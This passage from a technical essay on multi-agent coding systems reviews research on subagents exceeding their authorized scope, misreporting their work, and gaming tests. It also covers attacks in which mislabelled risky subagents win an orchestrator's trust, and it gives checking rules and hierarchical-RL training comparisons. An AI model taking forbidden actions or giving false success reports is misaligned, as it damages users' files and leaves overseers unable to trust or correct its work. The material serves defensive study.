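OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had much lower rates than the other three products, which ran with permissive settings. Its agents also completed slightly more of the tasks, so asking first didn't obviously hinder them. However, the products differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

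Stating the scope in the prompt also helped. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a passage listing what the user had authorized. Without that passage, the overeager rate in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect may be smaller in general, since the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 when they also varied other features of the scenarios.

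These rates count even a single forbidden action, including the agent's first, so they measure overreach, which is only part of drift. They are probably also a little high, because a human reviewer who checked a sample of 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the positive verdicts. All the disagreements were in one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it searched for scenarios that would provoke it, so its rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

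### Broken instructions in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what developers object to. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent, and kept 16,118 episodes that the conversation clearly supported. An episode could have more than one label.

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
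| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreporting the work | 22.58% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% |

The percentages are shares of the problems found, not of sessions. Overreach often started with a misunderstanding, since 39.29% of overreach episodes also involved a misreading. Some agents took a question about the code as permission to change it, and others responded to a small request by adding new infrastructure.

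Forgetting seems to explain less of this drift than the experiments might suggest. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of episodes to the agent losing earlier context, and 36.49% to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction it had received. The second category is a catch-all, though, and the judge model matched the human labels for causes only 72% of the time. The study also didn't measure whether departures grew within a session.

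Problems became less frequent per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026. Violations of instructions made up a growing share of the remaining problems, while the share involving overreach fell. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards working code more readily than following a developer's particular wishes.

Most episodes only wasted time and reduced trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, but developers were watching these agents. Among problems with a resolution recorded in the log, the agent corrected itself in only 2.99% of cases and acted after the developer objected in 91.49%. Usually nobody is watching a subagent until it returns its report. The study can't show how much worse this makes the problem, because it merged the subagents' output with that of the agents that called them.

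### Keeping a subagent to its brief

Restating the instructions is the best-tested remedy, although it has been tested mostly on single agents. In *Drift No More?* (2025), reminders of the goal reduced divergence in long conversations, and the divergence eventually levelled off. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that inserts short reminders just before the decisions where it tends to go wrong. In early experiments, the model complied noticeably more often when the reminders were user messages rather than system messages.

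A program outside the subagent should keep the original limits and supply the reminders. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that when an agent compresses a long context, it can silently erase limits. A reminder written from the compressed version would lack them too. Paraphrasing can also distort a limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of an order not to delete anything outside one folder becoming an order to clean up irrelevant files.

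The evidence that shorter subtasks reduce drift is indirect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell as the number of steps grew on every task that wasn't trivial for the model, but it measured errors in general rather than departures from instructions. A shorter subtask gives a subagent less of its own bad behaviour to copy, but the DELEGATE-52 results show that damage to files can still carry over from one subtask to the next.

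Checkpoints are the closest equivalent of interrupting an option. An orchestrator could inspect the changed files periodically, or when the tests first pass, since further edits are then hard to justify. Some current systems already let an orchestrator interrupt a subagent. None of these studies tested whether checkpoints reduce drift, or how often an orchestrator should pause the work. Magentic-One's regular reviews improved its results, but they were checks on whether the team was making progress, and a subagent rewriting the payment module would appear to be making progress.

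Enforced permissions work whether or not the subagent attends to its instructions. If the payment module is read-only, the subagent can't rewrite it. The low rates in OpenHands are encouraging, but Qu and colleagues compared whole products rather than testing one product with and without its permission rules. Permissions can also be wrong, as on the commercial platform where an agent spent 107 turns locked out of the file that contained the defect. The subagent therefore needs a way to request access, and the orchestrator has to check each request against the user's original limits instead of approving whatever would let the work continue.

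Permissions also can't stop drift made up entirely of permitted actions. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports three simulations of 1,000 steps each in which agents drifted further and further from their original behaviour without triggering the enforcement rules. Even if the subagent could write only to the refund file, it could still rewrite the whole file instead of making a one-line repair.

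## When an orchestrator should check a report

Permissions can limit what a subagent does but not what it claims in its report, so the orchestrator still has to decide whether to accept each report or spend resources checking it.

### What a success report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a report deserves as evidence. Let p be the chance that a subtask is complete before the orchestrator reads the report. Let t be the chance that the subagent reports success when the work is complete, and f the chance that it does so when the work is incomplete. Then

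P(complete | success report) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a subagent completes 70% of its subtasks and reports success on all of those. If it also reports success on 20% of its failures, a success report raises the chance that the subtask is complete from 70% to 92%. If it reports success on 80% of its failures, the chance rises only to 74%. If it reports success on all of them, the chance stays at 70%, because the orchestrator gets the same report whether or not the subtask is complete. This was the case with the small models in the browser test, which never reported a failure.

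The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, mostly with single agents reporting to a user, come close to this extreme. Agents touched every file in 366 of 1,140 runs, or 32.1%. In 152 of the other 774 runs, the agent admitted that it had skipped something, which leaves 622 incomplete runs with no such warning. If no agent with a complete run admitted a gap, the chance that a review without a warning was complete is

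366 / (366 + 622) = 37.0%

The absence of a warning therefore shifts the estimate by less than five percentage points. The shift is even smaller if some agents with complete runs also mentioned a gap, for instance because they had only skimmed a file. Smyth and colleagues didn't count these agents, but if such cases made up a tenth of the complete runs, the estimate would be 34.6%.

An admission is much stronger evidence. Under the same assumption, a review with an admitted gap is certainly incomplete, so an orchestrator should nearly always believe a subagent that reports a failure.

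The value of silence also depends on the model:

| Model | Complete runs | Incomplete runs without a warning | Chance of completeness before reading the report | Chance when the report admits no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 39% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 40 | 47% | 54% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 62 | 18% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 75 | 22% | 22.7% |

When a report from Claude Opus 5 mentions no gaps, the probability that the work has none rises by 13 percentage points, because that model reported 25 of its 61 gaps. For GPT-5.6-luna, the rise is less than one point. An orchestrator that uses several models therefore needs a separate record of how reliable each one's reports are, ideally for each kind of task.

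In the controlled experiment on delegation, 67.5% of the runs with subagents touched every file. The share was 68.9% among the runs whose final answer mentioned no gap, so an answer without one was barely more likely to come from a run that had touched every file.

### A rule for checking

Let q be the chance that the work is incomplete after the orchestrator has read the report. A check finds a share d of such failures and costs c. Let L be the extra loss if the failure comes to light later instead of now. The check prevents an expected loss of qdL, so it is worth running when

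qdL > c

Equivalently, the orchestrator should check when q is greater than c/(dL).

Suppose that testing the refund function takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of failures, and that a fault that reaches customers takes 300 minutes to fix. Testing saves time on average if the chance of failure is above 2/(0.8 × 300), or about 0.8%, so the orchestrator should test the function even if the subagent is right 99% of the time. Now suppose the subagent has summarized a long document for background reading. Checking the summary takes 10 minutes, and an error would waste 20. With the same detection rate, the threshold is 62.5%, so the orchestrator should usually accept the summary without checking it.

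Checks can also reject good work. If a check wrongly fails a share a of complete subtasks, and each false alarm wastes W, the condition becomes

qdL > c + (1 − q)aW

If a test fails 5% of correct repairs and each false alarm causes 30 minutes of needless work, the refund threshold rises from 0.8% to about 1.4%. That is still low, but false alarms matter more when failures are rare, because nearly all the work being checked is correct.

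An orchestrator will rarely have exact values for any of these quantities, but it could estimate q by checking a random sample of reports, including some that look convincing. Even rough values can show that a quick test of payment code is worth running and a slow check of an unimportant summary is not. The report affects the rule only through q, so if a subagent always reports success, the orchestrator can decide before the report arrives whether to check it.

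### Failures that accumulate

A small risk in each subtask becomes a large one for the whole job. If each of n subtasks has an independent chance u of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of the subtasks with success reports are actually incomplete. A check that finds 80% of them lowers u from 5% to 1%.

| | 5 subtasks | 10 subtasks | 20 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
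| No checks | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| A check on each subtask | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

For a job of 20 subtasks to have a 90% chance of no undetected failures, u, the chance of an undetected failure on each subtask, can be at most about 0.5%. A subagent can easily exceed that rate and still seem reliable on any single subtask.

Real failures aren't fully independent. If all the subagents misread the same instruction, they may fail together, so jobs with at least one failure are less common but much worse. Subtasks can also depend on one another. An error in the first of ten affects everything built on it, so L is larger for early subtasks and the threshold for checking them is lower.

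### What orchestrators do with reports

There is little direct evidence on how often orchestrators check their subagents' reports. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 warns that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them, but gives no rate. The warning came from another model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft left out Opus 5's behaviour as an orchestrator, although internal reports and preliminary measurements had indicated the problem. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse subagents in future assessments.

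Opus 5 can notice bad evidence when it works alone. In another test, Anthropic gave it datasets with planted flaws, or code that mishandled the data, for example by recording broken measurements as zero. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time. The difference may be that it had the data in that test, whereas an orchestrator usually receives a subagent's report without the data behind it.

Some Anthropic staff had the opposite complaint, that Opus 5 kept rechecking answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI news summary, Anthropic advises developers to drop verification instructions written for earlier models because they make Opus 5 check too much. A general instruction to verify more could therefore lead a model to recheck its own answers without checking its subagents' claims more carefully.

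In the card's multi-agent benchmarks, a team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. These benchmarks don't settle when an orchestrator should check a report, because Anthropic measured the teams' accuracy, speed and cost, but not how often the lead agent verified a claim.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether models can learn that a source is unreliable. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scouts. The scouts followed scripts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models did better. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85%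 accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

The overlap between the scouts matters for delegation, even though the listener hadn't delegated anything to them. An orchestrator normally splits a task so that no two subagents do the same work. That is efficient, but it removes the contradictions that would reveal a false report. Assigning a few files to two subagents would restore some of those contradictions, though both subagents would have to read the same files.

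### Labels that win trust

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested real orchestrators with subagents. They ran eight orchestrator models, in up to three agent products each, on TrustFork, their benchmark of 1,890 tasks. Each task has four subagents. One has a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction on a web page, and the other three act in the user's interest. The orchestrator sees labels describing the subagents, and some labels are false.

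Orchestrators obtained an answer from the risky subagent in 25.9% of tasks when model families were labelled correctly, and in 74.6% when the labels reversed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own family. In one run, an outside model labelled as family received permission to run a faulty cleaning program, which deleted every cache directory. The subagent actually from the family only inspected the program. In the examples Mao and colleagues publish, the set of subagents changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole increase.

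When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky answer, orchestrators still acted on that answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and product. The lowest rate in OpenCode was 48.6%, for GPT-5.6-Sol. These are simulated attacks, so the figures don't measure how often an orchestrator accepts an ordinary false report of success. They do show that a correct objection may not change an orchestrator's decision if it has already settled on which subagent to rely on.

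The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence arrived and the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it corrected course after that action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. In the checking rule, L rises sharply when a subagent's next step can't be undone, so the orchestrator should check before it permits that step.

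Mao and colleagues tried three defences. Hiding the labels was the most consistent, improving 20 of 24 measures. Proving the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three products, perhaps because it made a risky subagent's label more convincing. An orchestrator would do better to judge a subagent by its past results on similar work than by its maker's name.

### Rejecting correct work

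An orchestrator that distrusts every report may give too little weight to a decisive fact that only one subagent holds. In a second experiment, Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all shared supported the wrong choice, while facts held by individual agents supported the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents either didn't press the decisive fact or gave it too little weight when another agent did.

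An orchestrator does better on the scout test by doubting an odd report but better on the group test by believing one, so making a model generally more suspicious would help with the first and hurt with the second. The orchestrator has to check the claim on which the reports disagree, and a majority vote among subagents is a poor substitute for checking it.

*Lost in Delegation* allows a comparison of two ways in which orchestrators expressed doubt about their search subagents. For facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs:

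| Response to an answer | Share of all answers | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator questioned or rejected it | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| The orchestrator delegated the same question again | 6.6% | 6.4% |

Orchestrators rarely questioned an answer, but the answers they did question were usually wrong. They repeated the question about as often after a correct answer as after answers in general, so they weren't responding to any real sign of error when they repeated it. The pattern was the same for newer facts. The averages may weight the models differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. Asking again takes as much work as the original search, and the second answer still lacks the evidence needed to judge it.

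### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript, the full record of the subagent's actions | Skipped work, invented actions and results that belong to something else | A lot of reading, often tens of thousands of tokens | Real work and passing tests in the record can make a false claim look supported |
| Inspecting the final state | Missing files, undelivered changes and edits outside the brief's limits | Little, if the orchestrator knows where to look | It doesn't show whether the subagent did the work it reported, and some damage leaves no visible trace |
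| Running tests | Wrong behaviour in the situations the tests cover | Computing time, plus the work of writing the tests | The subagent may have gamed the tests, or they may cover too little |
| Asking a second model | Problems that nobody wrote a test for | Another model's reading time | The second model can raise false alarms or make the same mistake as the first |

One check may not be enough to catch a false claim, as the developer sessions that Yang and colleagues studied show. In one session, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, filtered its output down to the line counting the checked files, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. A hurried reader might have accepted the claim because the transcript showed that the program had run. Running the program again with its full output would have tested the claim.

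In another session, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a stand-in for the real application, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung as soon as the user tried it. Here the agent's own test was the weak evidence, and to check the report, the orchestrator would have had to start the plugin in the real application.

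Inspecting the final state works well for claims about delivery, but the orchestrator has to inspect what the user will receive. In one case, an agent reported that a repair was already in a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project). The developers had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so the new code was in the branch but not in the merged version. An orchestrator would have caught the error by checking the merged version, but not by checking the branch.

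None of these checks replaces the others. Only the transcript can reveal that a report overclaims when the result is correct, but even a complete transcript doesn't show that the code works.

### Automatic detection of false reports

An orchestrator can leave the reading to another model. Yang and colleagues built a detector that judges each claim it can check and returns the relevant evidence. Its alarms were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the same underlying model with a simple prompt.

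The published rates imply that about a fifth of the tested claims were unfaithful. Among claims the detector did not flag, 3.3% were unfaithful, compared with 9.8% for the simple prompt. The absence of a flag from the detector is therefore much more informative than the absence of one from the agents in the file reviews. But a report contained almost six testable claims on average, so some reports with no flags will still include an unfaithful claim.

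The detector's errors also show that the right standard of proof is hard to set. It correctly flagged an agent's claim that a page had "infinite scroll" when the code used a button to load more entries. But it also flagged a claim that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Installation normally creates that file, and the human annotators accepted the inference. A stricter detector would probably catch more false claims but also lead to more needless checks.

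Yang and colleagues tested single agents reporting to developers, and their detector had the full transcript. An orchestrator that receives only the final message would need access to the subagent's transcript to use this detector. The detector compares a report only with the transcript up to that point, so if the transcript contains too little evidence to settle a claim, someone still has to run a test or inspect the result.

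### The cost of supervision

Checking on a subagent can undo one of the main benefits of delegation, which is keeping the subagent's intermediate work out of the orchestrator's context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which four subagents were working on a software project. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool returned a subagent's raw transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and output, instead of a short status message. The same thing happened at a second check, and both transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session.

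The orchestrator later judged that these status checks had used more tokens than the four subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no token counts to confirm this and treats it as a hypothesis. He thinks the lasting problem is that irrelevant text draws the model's attention away from relevant text, and that a larger context window only leaves room for more of it.

Text already in the context also costs money, because a model processes its whole context again at every turn. If an orchestrator fetches a 30,000-token transcript and then takes 40 more turns, it processes another 1.2 million tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the cost c in the checking rule should still include these later turns. Garg's remedy is a standing instruction not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.

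Verification also takes time. When Mao and colleagues required a check before any file change, the average task time in OpenCode rose from 153 to 341 seconds. With Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, the verification failure score improved from 23.5 to 16.7, but the final harm score barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.3. In another product, OpenClaw, the same requirement worsened six of eight safety and quality measures. OpenClaw returned a safer answer to the orchestrator in only 20% of tasks, so the orchestrator often had no good evidence to check against.

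A separate model can read the transcript in its own context, which keeps most of the clutter out of the orchestrator's context. It can return a verdict and a few quoted lines, which the orchestrator can look up in the transcript. But the verdict is also a subagent's report, so an orchestrator that accepts it without looking at the evidence is only relying on a different model.

### When the verifier is the same model

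When two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, together they miss 4% if their errors are independent and 20% if they always miss the same faults. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between.

Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Anthropic expects copies to make the same bad decisions too. A verifier that shares the subagent's model could therefore make the same wrong assumption about how refunds should work, particularly if it has already read the subagent's explanation.

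In TrustFork, the orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from the same model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. This is only indirect evidence for using a different model, because it measures whether a correction changed the orchestrator's decision, not whether the verifier spotted the fault. The cheats that Ghosh's reviewer caught included those by other copies of the same model, which is evidence that a model can catch its own kind of cheating. However, those cheats were openly written special cases, and a shared misunderstanding would be harder to spot.

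A different kind of evidence is probably safer than a different brand of model. A test on a new discounted order doesn't depend on the subagent's interpretation of the code, as long as someone else works out the correct refund. For the refund function, the orchestrator could run the test suite, read only the failures, compare the list of changed files with the brief and try that new order. If the subagent also claims to have reviewed every part of the shop that uses refunds, these checks can't confirm it, but a second model could search the transcript for the files the subagent opened and list any it missed.

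## Training the two layers, and where the comparison fails

An orchestrator's checks catch delegation failures after they happen, but training could make those failures rarer. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning have worked since the 1990s on training an upper and a lower level together. This is harder than training one level, because each level is part of the other's environment and changes as it learns.

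### The same order, a different result

A manager learns which subgoals to set from records of the results of earlier ones. These records go out of date as the worker learns. Suppose a manager sets the subgoal "move 3 metres east" for a worker that controls a robot. The worker is only partly trained and moves the robot 1 metre, which happens to bring it to an apple worth 1 point. The manager's record now links "move 3 metres east" with an apple. After more training, the worker covers the full distance, and the same subgoal takes the robot past the apple.

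The manager could discard old records and learn only from new ones, but it would then need much more experience. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the old records and corrected them. In their system, HIRO, the manager sets a new goal at fixed intervals, as a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the worker earns more reward the closer it gets. Before reusing a record, HIRO replaces the goal in it with one that would make today's worker act as the old worker did. It looks for the goal g̃ that minimises

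Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here sᵢ and aᵢ are the recorded state and action at step i, g̃ᵢ is what remains of the goal at that step, and μ gives the action the current worker would choose. Searching every possible goal would take too long, so HIRO compares ten: the original goal, the change in state that occurred, and eight random goals close to that change.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot reached the end of a maze in 99% of trials, pushed a block out of its way to reach a target in 92%, and pushed a block into a chasm and crossed over it in 66%. A version with the main features of FeUdal Networks solved none of these tasks, though the researchers had to rebuild those features because the original code wasn't public.

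Leaving out the correction did surprisingly little harm on the easier tasks but clearly hurt performance on the two with blocks. Another variant avoided the problem by training the worker alone for two million steps, freezing it, and then training only the manager. This variant beat HIRO on a simpler task, collecting apples while avoiding bombs, but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to learn new movements as the robot reached new places.

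### Hindsight and impossible orders

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes a second source of instability. Besides improving, a worker tries random variations on its usual actions to learn, so the same order can lead to different results even when the worker hasn't improved in between. The paper's method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, rewrites the manager's record as though the manager had ordered the state the worker actually reached. The paper calls this substituted order a hindsight action.

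HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic can correct the same record differently. One example is the record of the robot that covered 1 metre and found the apple, assuming for simplicity that its movements depend only on the distance it was ordered to cover.

| Today's worker | Goal in HIRO's corrected record | Goal in Hierarchical Actor-Critic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Covers half the distance ordered | 2 metres east | 1 metre east |
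| Covers the full distance | 1 metre east | 1 metre east |

HIRO's correction chooses a goal to suit the worker's current policy, so it must be redone as that policy changes. The hindsight action is set only once, but it assumes a perfect worker, which may not exist yet. That assumption lets the manager start learning long plans early.

Hindsight alone never teaches the manager that some orders are impossible, because it replaces every order that the worker missed. Suppose a flag is 12 steps away and the worker may take at most 5 steps per subgoal. The manager gets −1 for each subgoal that leaves the robot short of the flag and 0 for the one that reaches it. A sensible plan takes three subgoals and scores −2. An order to go straight to the flag can't succeed, but the training data contains no record of it failing, and the manager's neural network may happen to estimate its value at −1. The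 manager would then keep giving that order.

Levy and colleagues solve this by testing randomly chosen subgoals. During a test, the worker has to follow its current policy without random variations. If it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty equal to the worker's step limit, here −5, for the order as originally given. That makes the impossible order worse than the three-subgoal plan. A miss outside a test carries no penalty, since the worker's random variations may have caused it. Levy and colleagues also tried two alternatives, omitting the tests and penalising every miss, and both did significantly worse.

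When the current worker can't carry out an order but a perfect one could, the manager gets both kinds of record. The hindsight records are more numerous, so the manager's estimates still tend to assume that the worker will learn to carry out the order.

In Levy and colleagues' comparison, Hierarchical Actor-Critic outperformed HIRO on all three robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports the opposite result for their relabelling methods on a maze task, so the better choice seems to depend on the task or the implementation.

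An orchestrator could learn from a similar penalty when it assigns a subtask that no subagent can complete. But Levy and colleagues use the robot's state to determine whether it missed a subgoal. If a training program relied on the subagent's own report instead, a false claim of success would cancel the penalty, and the orchestrator would learn to treat impossible subtasks as achievable.

### How a hierarchy can collapse

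Both systems reward the worker for reaching subgoals. When a system has to learn its options from the task's reward alone, the hierarchy often disappears. In option-critic, which learns options together with the policy for choosing them, the options may shrink to single steps. Nachum and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which one option runs for the whole episode and the upper level makes no further choices.

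Because single actions can already express the best policy, a learner that maximises reward has no lasting need for options, as *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out. *When Do Options Help?* identifies a more specific fault in option-critic. The method adjusts an option's chance of stopping according to

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − maxₒ′ Q(s, o′)

the value of continuing with option o minus the value of the best option available. If o is worth 5 and the best option is worth 6, A is −1 and the chance of stopping rises. If o is itself the best, A is 0 and nothing changes. A is never positive, so no update ever lowers the chance of stopping, and it drifts towards 1.

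Harb and colleagues counter this drift with a deliberation cost, which penalises each switch between options. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains the rule for ending an option separately from the policy that earns reward, and favours options that end in predictable states. Its options stayed distinct even though they were all trained on the same reward.

A hierarchy can also shrink because the learner stops using its options too early. Klissarov and colleagues describe this for systems that learn where an option can start. If an option fails from some state, the learner tries it there less often, so the option gets less of the practice it needs and keeps failing. An orchestrator whose first attempts at delegation go badly could fall into much the same pattern.

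### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

In August 2025, developers still coordinated most multi-agent systems through prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that the prompt in Anthropic's research system specified how many subagents to start, and predicted that laboratories would soon train models to make such choices. About half a year later, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) described how the Chinese company Moonshot had done so. The model's "agent swarm" could use up to 100 subagents, and the next version's up to 300, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026.

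Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and their reports counted as observations of the environment, like the output of a search tool. One reason was stability, since a frozen subagent's behaviour doesn't change while the orchestrator learns. The other was the difficulty of credit assignment, or deciding which agent deserves the reward. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't reliably show how well a subagent did, because the orchestrator may have corrected its mistakes or ignored its excellent work.

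Moonshot started with small subagents for efficiency and switched to larger ones later. That switch also changes the result of a given brief, but it happens at a planned point instead of after every update.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. With this term alone, the orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. The term r_parallel therefore rewards it for starting subagents. But an orchestrator can earn this reward by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero.

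As a hypothetical example of how the terms work together, suppose both weights start at 0.3. Starting many subagents earns an r_parallel of 1, and starting a few earns 0.5. The pointless subagents finish 10% of their subtasks, and the useful ones finish 90%.

| Orchestrator's behaviour | r_perf early in training | With r_parallel added | With both bonuses | Late in training, bonuses at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
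| Does everything itself | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Starts many pointless subagents | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Starts a few useful subagents | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Early on, useful delegation scores less than working alone because the orchestrator isn't yet good at it. A bonus for starting subagents favours pointless delegation, and the second bonus corrects this. Together, the bonuses give the orchestrator time to practise. In the last column, practice has raised the score for useful delegation from 0.45 to 0.65, so the orchestrator keeps delegating after the bonuses are removed. Without that improvement, it would go back to working alone, which would be the right choice for such a task.

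The term r_finish is similar to Levy and colleagues' penalty, since both give the upper level less reward for subtasks that the lower level can't complete. It depends as much as the penalty does on how the training program decides that a subtask is complete.

Moonshot also limited the time an attempt could take, counted in critical steps. When several subagents run at once, only the slowest one's steps count. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the total is 41 critical steps. Dividing the same work evenly, at 20 steps each, takes 21. Adding a fourth subagent with nothing to do saves no time. Moonshot chose training tasks, such as searching many sources, that were hard to finish within the limit without delegation, but didn't instruct the model to delegate.

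On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But training for parallel work doesn't guarantee good division of labour. Gao and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than the other orchestrators they tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. They attribute the time saved to how well an orchestrator arranges subtasks, particularly whether it avoids waiting and repeated work.

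### Training both layers

Frozen subagents, like a frozen worker in HIRO, can't adapt to the orders they receive. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the objection that if a developer deploys the newly trained model in both roles, the orchestrator will be working with different subagents from those it trained with. The paper's system, LEAD-RL, trains a single model on its work in both roles.

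This brings back the credit problem that Moonshot avoided. The simplest approach is to give every agent the team's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that an agent then gets the same signal whether it helped or did harm. The paper's method instead estimates how the result would have changed without one agent's contribution, with the others held fixed.

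LEAD-RL uses a judge model instead. It runs each question several times and compares every final answer's score with the average. If one of four attempts is right, the right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, in units of the standard deviation. The judge then labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label decides whether the advantage reaches that subagent. (The table leaves out a later scaling step.)

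| Judge's label | Subagent's credit when the team was right | Subagent's credit when the team was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

A label can block the team's signal but never reverse it, so a helpful report in a failed attempt is neither penalized nor rewarded. If the judge's confidence is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

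On BrowseComp, LEAD-RL scored 2.49 percentage points higher than the same kind of joint training with shared credit, and used 24.5% fewer critical steps. This is direct evidence from an orchestrator with subagents, and it suggests that how training assigns credit to subagents affects the whole system.

LEAD-RL differs from Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding because the judge evaluates whether a report advanced the research, regardless of the brief. A subagent that perfectly carried out a misguided brief would probably receive a neutral label and share the penalty for the wrong answer. The judge also reads the reference answer and the subagent's tool outputs, and can label a report harmful for making unsupported claims. This gives subagents a direct incentive not to report false success, at least when the judge detects it.

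No method in the May 2026 survey explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop, although stopping rules have been part of the definition of an option in hierarchical reinforcement learning since 1999.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

In form, an orchestrator sets goals for its subagents as a manager does for its workers. But a worker in Dayan and Hinton's maze had to learn from rewards what "east" meant, while a subagent can understand a brief it has never seen before. This ability removes much of the early confusion in joint training, but it also means that an orchestrator can start delegating without having learned which briefs its subagents handle well.

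The comparison also depends on the upper level receiving less information than the lower one. This is even more true of an orchestrator that relies on its subagents' reports.

The comparison's weakest assumption is that subagents' behaviour comes from rewards for what an upper level could see. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the worker learns its habits from rewards for carrying out its manager's orders. Most deployed subagents probably weren't trained this way. Moonshot deliberately kept its subagents out of the orchestrator's training. The survey found that public documents for Codex and Claude Code describe how the agents work together, but not whether coordination was a target of reinforcement learning. A subagent in these products may be a general model that was never trained to carry out an orchestrator's briefs.

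This is the strongest objection to the comparison. Reward hiding, for example, predicts what a worker learns when its manager rewards it only for obedience, so it doesn't apply to a worker whose manager has never rewarded it. The objection is weaker against results that hold for any fixed worker. An order can be impossible, and a summary can omit what matters, no matter how the worker was trained.

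### Does ordinary training supply the pressure?

One reply is that subagents have already been trained in a similar arrangement, with a grader in place of the orchestrator. After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning on tasks that a grader scores. The grader may be a test suite or another model, and it often checks only part of the work. If false claims earn reward during this training, the model may learn to make them and keep making them as a subagent.

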